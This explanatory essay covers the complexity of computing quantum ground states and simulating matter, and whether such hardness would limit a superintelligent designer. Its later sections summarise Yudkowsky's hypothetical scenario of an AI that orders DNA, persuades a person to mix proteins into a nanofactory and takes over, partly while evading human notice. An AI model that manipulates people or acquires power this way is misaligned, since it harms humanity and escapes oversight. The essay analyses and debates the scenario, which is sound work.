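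For arbitrary networks, allowing a larger error has so far saved quantum computers little time. Gharibian and colleagues give the best general algorithm. In their proof, they show that there are many low-energy states by scrambling a small random fraction of the qubits in the ground state. Each term involves few qubits, so scrambling raises the energy only slightly, but it can produce exponentially many states. A search from a random start can therefore find a low-energy state more easily. With two-qubit terms and an allowed error of 1% of the total interaction strength, the time grows as $2^{0.4971n}$, compared with $2^{0.5n}$ for the basic method. For 100 qubits, this saves less than a fifth of the time.

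| How the particles interact | Total error of one over a polynomial | Error of a constant fraction of the total interaction strength |
|---|---|---|
| With neighbors on a square or cubic lattice | QMA-complete | Polynomial time, with a huge constant |
| In an arbitrary network, each with a few others | QMA-complete | NP-hard; QMA-hard if the quantum PCP conjecture is true |
| Nearly all pairs, with comparable strengths | QMA-complete | Polynomial time |

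Solids resemble the first row more than the second, so even a proof of the quantum PCP conjecture would not show that the energy per atom of a crystal is hard to estimate.

### Whether matter finds its ground state

Cooling a system is a physical way to look for its ground state. If every system reached its ground state after cooling for a time polynomial in its size, a quantum computer could solve the local Hamiltonian problem by simulating the system and its cold surroundings for that time and then measuring the energy. BQP would then equal QMA. If the two classes differ, some systems cannot reach their ground states in polynomial time, and experiments on them measure the properties of other states.

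Scott Aaronson discussed a tabletop version in his 2005 essay *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*. Dipping two glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water leaves a film that joins the pegs in a network. The film's energy is proportional to its length, so its ground state is the shortest possible network, which is NP-hard to find. People had suggested that soap films solve this problem instantly. Aaronson tried it and found that with three or four pegs the film usually, but not always, formed the shortest network, and that it did so less reliably with more pegs.

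Glasses get stuck in a similar way. When a liquid cools quickly, its atoms slow down before they can arrange themselves into a crystal, and the solid keeps a disordered structure with higher energy than the crystal. In spin glasses, such as copper with a few percent of manganese, the magnetic state keeps changing slowly for as long as anyone measures it.

Slow relaxation does not by itself show that a ground state is hard to compute. Diamond turns into graphite too slowly to notice, yet chemists know the structure of graphite. Silica glass also has well-known crystalline forms of lower energy. In both materials, an energy barrier keeps the atoms from rearranging, but a person calculating the energy can start from the lower-energy crystal. Hardness does imply slow relaxation, but only for some instances.

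Cooling does find a local minimum, a state whose energy a small exchange with the surroundings cannot lower. Chi-Fang Chen, Hsin-Yuan Huang, John Preskill and Leo Zhou proved in 2023 that a quantum computer can always find such a minimum efficiently, with an algorithm that imitates cooling. They also constructed two-dimensional Hamiltonians for which every local minimum is a ground state that encodes the result of a quantum computation. An ordinary computer therefore cannot find local minima efficiently in every case unless it can efficiently simulate quantum computers.

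Temperature further limits the relevance of the hardest instances. The spin coupling between two hydrogen atoms 10 bohrs apart is about a millionth of a hartree, which corresponds to about 0.3 kelvin. At higher temperatures, heat scrambles the spins. A promise gap of $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$ hartree corresponds to less than a ten-millionth of a kelvin. In most stable molecules, by contrast, exciting the electrons takes far more energy than room temperature provides, so the electrons settle into the ground state and the fixed-nuclei calculation is the right one.

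### Simulating what matter does

To predict how a sample behaves, one can follow it from its starting state instead of looking for its ground state. After a time $t$, a system with Hamiltonian $H$ is in the state $e^{-iHt}|\psi_0\rangle$. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed how a quantum computer can calculate this for a sum of terms $H_1 + \dots + H_m$ that each act on a few particles. It divides the time into $r$ short steps and applies the terms one after another in each:

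$$e^{-iHt} \approx \left(e^{-iH_1t/r}\,e^{-iH_2t/r}\cdots e^{-iH_mt/r}\right)^r.$$

Because the order of the terms matters, the approximation has an error of at most $\frac{t^2}{2r}\sum_{j<k}\lVert H_jH_k - H_kH_j\rVert$. On a chain of 100 spins with bonds of strength 1, only neighboring bonds contribute, and the sum is at most about 200. For $t = 100$, keeping this bound to 1% takes $10^8$ steps, or about $10^{10}$ two-qubit gates. Better algorithms need a number of gates proportional to the number of spins times the duration, up to logarithmic factors.

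Simulating the dynamics from a starting state that a quantum computer can prepare is therefore in BQP. Finding the ground state of the same Hamiltonian can be QMA-hard, because the definition of a ground state doesn't specify a process for preparing it. Classical computers aren't guaranteed to simulate even the dynamics efficiently. Any quantum computation can be written as the evolution of a local Hamiltonian, so an efficient classical method for all cases could also solve every problem that quantum computers solve efficiently.

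The number of gates a quantum computer needs is polynomial in the duration it simulates, but that duration can be long. One second is about $4 \times 10^{16}$ atomic units of time, the natural scale for electrons. Even if the computer needed only one gate per atom for each unit, following 1,000 atoms for a microsecond would take $4 \times 10^{13}$ gates. At a million gates per second, that is more than a year, and real algorithms need many more gates. In practice, this method cannot follow a material that relaxes over centuries. Chemists avoid much of the computation by treating the nuclei as classical particles and looking only at the rare moments when something changes, but those shortcuts depend on the system.

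The simulation must also include enough of the surroundings to carry away heat. Each run produces one of the possible outcomes at random, so a melt can crystallize in different places or forms from one run to the next, as it does in a laboratory.

Finally, the calculation needs a known starting state. This is often easy to provide for manufactured materials, which begin as gases, melts or solutions of known molecules. High temperatures can also make the starting state easier to prepare. Ainesh Bakshi, Allen Liu, Ankur Moitra and Ewin Tang proved in 2024 that above a certain fixed temperature, the thermal states of spin systems with local interactions have no entanglement and can be prepared efficiently. Minerals and enzymes, however, are the product of millions of years of geology or evolution. Their present state may be hard to work out from their composition, and simulating their whole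 history is impractical. Chemists can instead measure the structure of a sample and start the calculation from there, as they did with the FeMo cofactor.

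## Arguments over whether hardness limits a superintelligent designer

A designer has to decide what material to make before there is a sample to measure. If a computer could reliably predict the properties of any proposed structure, this decision would mostly require thinking, and a sufficiently intelligent machine could make it quickly. Some accounts of the danger from AI describe a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that invents decisive technologies in roughly this way. Critics reply that simulating matter is intractable for any intelligence.

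Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, uses nanotechnology as his standard example in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins, which assemble into a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines. The plan leaves little room for trial and error, so the AI must predict how the proteins will fold and interact. Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask "how do you know even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem", and says this question has become less common since AlphaFold 2.

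Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expand on the example in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They guess that a superintelligence could work out how to build machines atom by atom, because this "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and testing need not take long. They add that the book's argument does not depend on this guess. Its takeover scenario does not use general-purpose atomic manufacturing, and they expect humanity to lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology exists. Hardness theorems could therefore weaken the nanotechnology example without rebutting the book's main argument.

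### The case that hardness binds

Critics who appeal to complexity theory usually argue from its generality. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hard problems will limit any AI as they limit people, because "the intractability results don't care how smart they are". *Universal Limits on Intelligence* makes the same point about P ≠ NP and lists simulation among the practical problems whose solution spaces grow exponentially.

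Adams does not discuss chemistry, but the theorems about electrons make his argument more specific. If BQP differs from QMA, no algorithm can efficiently find every ground-state energy, not even one that only a superintelligence could devise. Quantum computers do not remove this limit, because BQP already includes every problem they can solve efficiently. The argument about advice shows that training a network for any length of time does not remove it either, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

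Some of the properties that designers want most occur in strongly correlated matter. Certain copper oxides conduct electricity without resistance above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, and physicists still disagree about why. Even in the much simpler Hubbard model, the competing states differ only slightly in energy. Many catalysts contain transition metals, whose electrons can also be strongly correlated.

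The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that difficulty is common. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* offers some evidence that it is, explaining that many kinds of quantum systems evolve into highly entangled states that are hard for an ordinary computer to sample from, and that this hardness "appears to be generic in quantum physics". Sampling means producing measurement results for all the particles together, with the right frequencies. A designer more often wants a few averages, such as an energy or a conductivity, which can be much easier to compute. A quantum computer could do the sampling, so this difficulty mainly limits an AI that has only ordinary computers.

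Design requires a search over candidates as well as these calculations. If a structure has 20 positions in a row and ten possible components for each, there are $10^{20}$ candidates, and trying them all at a million calculations per second would take about three million years. If the desired property is a sum of contributions from neighboring pairs, the method for the Ising chain finds the best candidate from only 1,900 such contributions. But if every position affects every other, there may be no such shortcut.

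Finding a stable design can be harder than finding a single ground-state energy. To prove that some molecule in a family has an energy below a threshold, Merlin can send Arthur the design and its ground state, so this search problem is still in QMA. But a designer usually also needs the molecule not to turn into something else. That may require showing that certain competing arrangements have energies above a threshold, and Merlin has no known short proof of such a claim.

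The conclusion still depends on unproved conjectures. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen lists the possibility that such conjectures are false as one way around a hardness result. But few theorists expect anyone to find a polynomial-time algorithm for QMA-hard problems.

### Scaling of known methods

A different argument concerns the methods chemists use now. Branwen quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that computational chemistry is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. Naam writes that even the fastest and least accurate methods take time proportional to the square of the system's size.

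Branwen replies that a powerful AI could obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. But in chemistry, a millionfold increase would let a CCSD(T) calculation, whose running time grows as $n^7$ with the size $n$ of the molecule, handle a molecule only about seven times larger. Full configuration interaction could handle only about ten more electrons.

A better algorithm can help much more. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a design for a gear of about 3,500 atoms. Standard CCSD(T) would take about $6 \times 10^{17}$ times as long for this gear as for a similar molecule of ten atoms. The version that ignores weak correlations between distant electrons takes time nearly proportional to size for hydrocarbon chains. If it scaled as well for the gear, the factor would be about 350. Naam's observation therefore applies to particular methods, and a cleverer designer might find methods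 without that limit. The hardness theorems apply to all methods, but only for families of systems that include the difficult instances.

### Who chooses the instance

Adams suggests using hard problems to confine AIs, as cryptographers use them to stop eavesdroppers. But in cryptography, the defender chooses the problem instance, and the attacker has to solve that one. A designer of materials has no such opponent and can discard any structure whose properties are too hard to calculate.

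Eric Drexler made this kind of choice in *Nanosystems* (1992), the classic book on machines built atom by atom. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that he analyzed computers made of moving diamond rods because they were easier to analyze at the time than electronic ones. Diamond is also a good choice by the standards of complexity theory, because it has a wide band gap of about 5.5 electronvolts and its electrons are weakly correlated.

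Assembling a structure can be harder to simulate than the structure itself. Placing atoms one at a time means breaking and forming bonds, and a stretched bond can be strongly correlated even when the finished structure is not. A designer who wants to plan the assembly on a computer must calculate these steps accurately. But each step involves fairly few atoms, and the hardness theorems concern how difficulty grows with size, so they give little reason to think that the individual steps are too hard to calculate.

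Sometimes a property that is hard to predict in one class of materials is easier to predict in another. In the 2010s, theorists calculated that certain hydrogen-rich compounds would superconduct at high temperatures under enormous pressure. Experiments later confirmed several of these predictions, including superconductivity at about 250 kelvin in lanthanum hydride. In these compounds, vibrations of the atoms bind the electrons into pairs, a mechanism that calculations based on density functional theory describe fairly well. But lanthanum hydride needs more than a million atmospheres of pressure, which makes it useless for power lines. A designer who avoids materials that are hard to predict may find the desired property only under impractical conditions.

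Protein folding is used to debate whether success on easy instances of a problem extends to hard ones. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* attributes to Yudkowsky the argument that folding had to be learnable because evolution repeatedly found proteins that fold. The essay replies that evolution found "a tractable island inside an intractable ocean". It argues that AlphaFold's success on natural proteins does not show that folding is easy in general.

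That is right, but the essay also claims that any solver specialized to natural proteins must fail outside them. If P differs from NP, NP-hardness implies only that an efficient solver must fail on some sequences. It could still work for many sequences that evolution never tried, and a designer who finds something useful among those does not need the rest. Yudkowsky's scenario does require proteins that do things no known protein does, and neither the record of evolution nor the hardness theorems settle whether an AI could predict their behavior.

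Another way to avoid a hard instance is to change the task. Branwen gives the example of warehouse robots, which don't need to see as well as people if the floor has painted lines or barcodes. In chemistry, the equivalent might be choosing a rigid molecule that does the same job as a flexible one but has fewer shapes to calculate.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern deterministic and fully general algorithms as inputs grow without limit. The points about generality and growing inputs matter for design, but the point about determinism does not apply to QMA-hardness, since BQP already allows algorithms that make random choices and occasional errors.

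### Good enough designs

An engineer rarely needs the best possible design. If one candidate in a million works, random trials find a working one after about a million attempts on average, whether there are $10^{20}$ candidates or $10^{60}$. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that in invention generally, one success is enough even if a thousand other approaches fail.

Approximate answers can also be enough, although the required precision depends on the problem. Branwen cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a negligible error for planning a journey. The same relative error in the total energy of a single carbon atom would be about 0.018 hartree, or eleven times chemical accuracy. Chemists can often tolerate errors in total energies because they compare similar structures, and much of the error cancels. The cancellation is less reliable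 when the structures differ in how strongly their electrons are correlated.

Safety margins can make even large errors harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell, which would store oxygen under pressure in a shell of diamond or corundum. Freitas estimated that the shell would withstand 100,000 atmospheres and proposed filling it to 1,000, so it would hold even if his estimate of its strength were ten times too high. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the exact design might not work for other reasons.

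Catalysts leave much less room for error, because even an error as small as chemical accuracy changes a predicted reaction rate about fivefold. A designer can therefore rely on rough calculations more safely for a pressure vessel than for an enzyme.

Branwen also quotes Aaronson's observation that robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect heuristics than people do. This is a fair reply to the claim that hardness protects humanity from AI in general, but it does not show that good heuristics exist for any particular material.

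### A screening example

A designer can avoid materials whose properties are hard to compute only if some suitable materials are among those a computer can reliably assess. As an invented example, suppose there are one million candidate materials, a computer can reliably assess 90% of them, and one in 10,000 of all candidates is suitable, for a total of 100.

If suitability is unrelated to computational difficulty, about 90 of the 100 suitable candidates are computable, and the designer loses little by ignoring the others. But if the property occurs only in strongly correlated materials, and these make up the difficult tenth, the computer finds none of the suitable candidates.

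The computable share is 90% in both cases, so the observation that most molecules are weakly correlated does not settle whether a superintelligence could design what it wants. The search for a strong, light material is probably closer to the first case, because many weakly correlated solids are strong and light. The search for a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure may be closer to the second, although nobody knows whether a weakly correlated material could do this.

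Even in the second case, a designer can still test the difficult candidates. One in 1,000 of them is suitable, so a laboratory that picks at random needs about 1,000 tests to find one. This takes ten days at 100 tests a day, but 19 years at one test a week. An unreliable calculation could shorten the search. If it accepts every suitable material and wrongly accepts 10% of the others, about 10,000 candidates remain, including all 100 suitable ones. The laboratory then needs only about 100 tests.

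### Experiments in place of calculations

Researchers have often found useful materials whose properties they could not calculate. Before the First World War, Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at BASF tested thousands of mixtures to find a practical catalyst for making ammonia, more than a decade before Schrödinger published his equation. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller discovered superconductivity in a copper oxide by making samples and measuring their resistance. Within about a year, other researchers had found a related compound that superconducts above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. Neither group used a theory of strongly correlated electrons to choose which compounds to test.

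An AI with access to a laboratory could work in the same way. Measurement also shows how a material behaves in the state it reaches, whether or not that is the ground state. Results from one batch of samples can be used to train a model for choosing the next batch.

Measurement does not entirely remove the need for calculation, because someone has to interpret the data. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), Google researchers have suggested that experiments on quantum processors could help infer molecular structures from nuclear magnetic resonance data.

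However, experiments take time, equipment and materials. The designer must also work out how to make each sample, which can take longer than measuring it. Where hardness forces a designer to test instead of calculate, it slows invention but doesn't prevent it. Speed matters in Yudkowsky's scenario because a long program of experiments needs laboratories and suppliers, and gives people more time to notice the work.

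In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this objection. They compare research to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from 180 minutes to 72, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. Similarly, an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would still have to wait for experiments.

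They argue that thinking can also reduce the time spent waiting for experimental results. A superintelligence could learn more from existing data, run many tests at once, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is correct. They give the example of general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 but astronomers did not test on new data until 1919. Careful physicists did not need to wait for that test, because the theory already explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury.

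Discovering relativity is a poor comparison for predicting how a strongly correlated material behaves. Einstein lacked the right equations, and once he had them he could calculate Mercury's orbit by hand. Physicists have had the equations for a copper oxide for a century but still cannot solve them accurately enough. More thought may produce a better approximation or reveal a pattern in old measurements, but if the calculation is intractable, thinking faster does not make it feasible.

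Parallel testing is a better answer, because one sample's result does not depend on another's. It helps less when each batch depends on the results of the last. A project that needs 50 two-week rounds takes nearly two years, no matter how many samples each round includes or how quickly the designer thinks between rounds. A superintelligence could shorten the project by choosing more informative tests, which would reduce the number of rounds. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) predicts that a superintelligence would be much better than people at designing experiments but still unable to answer every question. The number of rounds an invention needs depends on the technology, and complexity theory does not predict it.

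### Obstacles that hardness neither creates nor removes

Some limits on prediction would remain even if every ground-state energy were easy to compute. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* discusses chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow until they affect large-scale motion. If an uncertainty grows tenfold every second, for example, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three seconds. Quantum mechanics also sets a lower limit on the initial uncertainty, however intelligent the observer is. In such cases the calculation may be easy, but the observer cannot measure the starting state precisely enough. This limit usually matters less for a solid at rest, whose strength or conductivity does not depend on the exact motion of each atom.

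A designer can also lack facts about a particular sample. Trace impurities can change silicon's conductivity enormously, so an exact solution for pure silicon does not predict how a given piece will behave. Even an exact binding energy for a drug would not predict what the molecule does in the rest of the body, and some side effects appear only after years of use.

Finally, a design still has to be manufactured. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a flawless one-kilogram sphere of diamond is easy to describe but harder to synthesize. Diamond's ground state is among the easier ones to calculate, but a manufacturer cannot learn from it how to grow the sphere.
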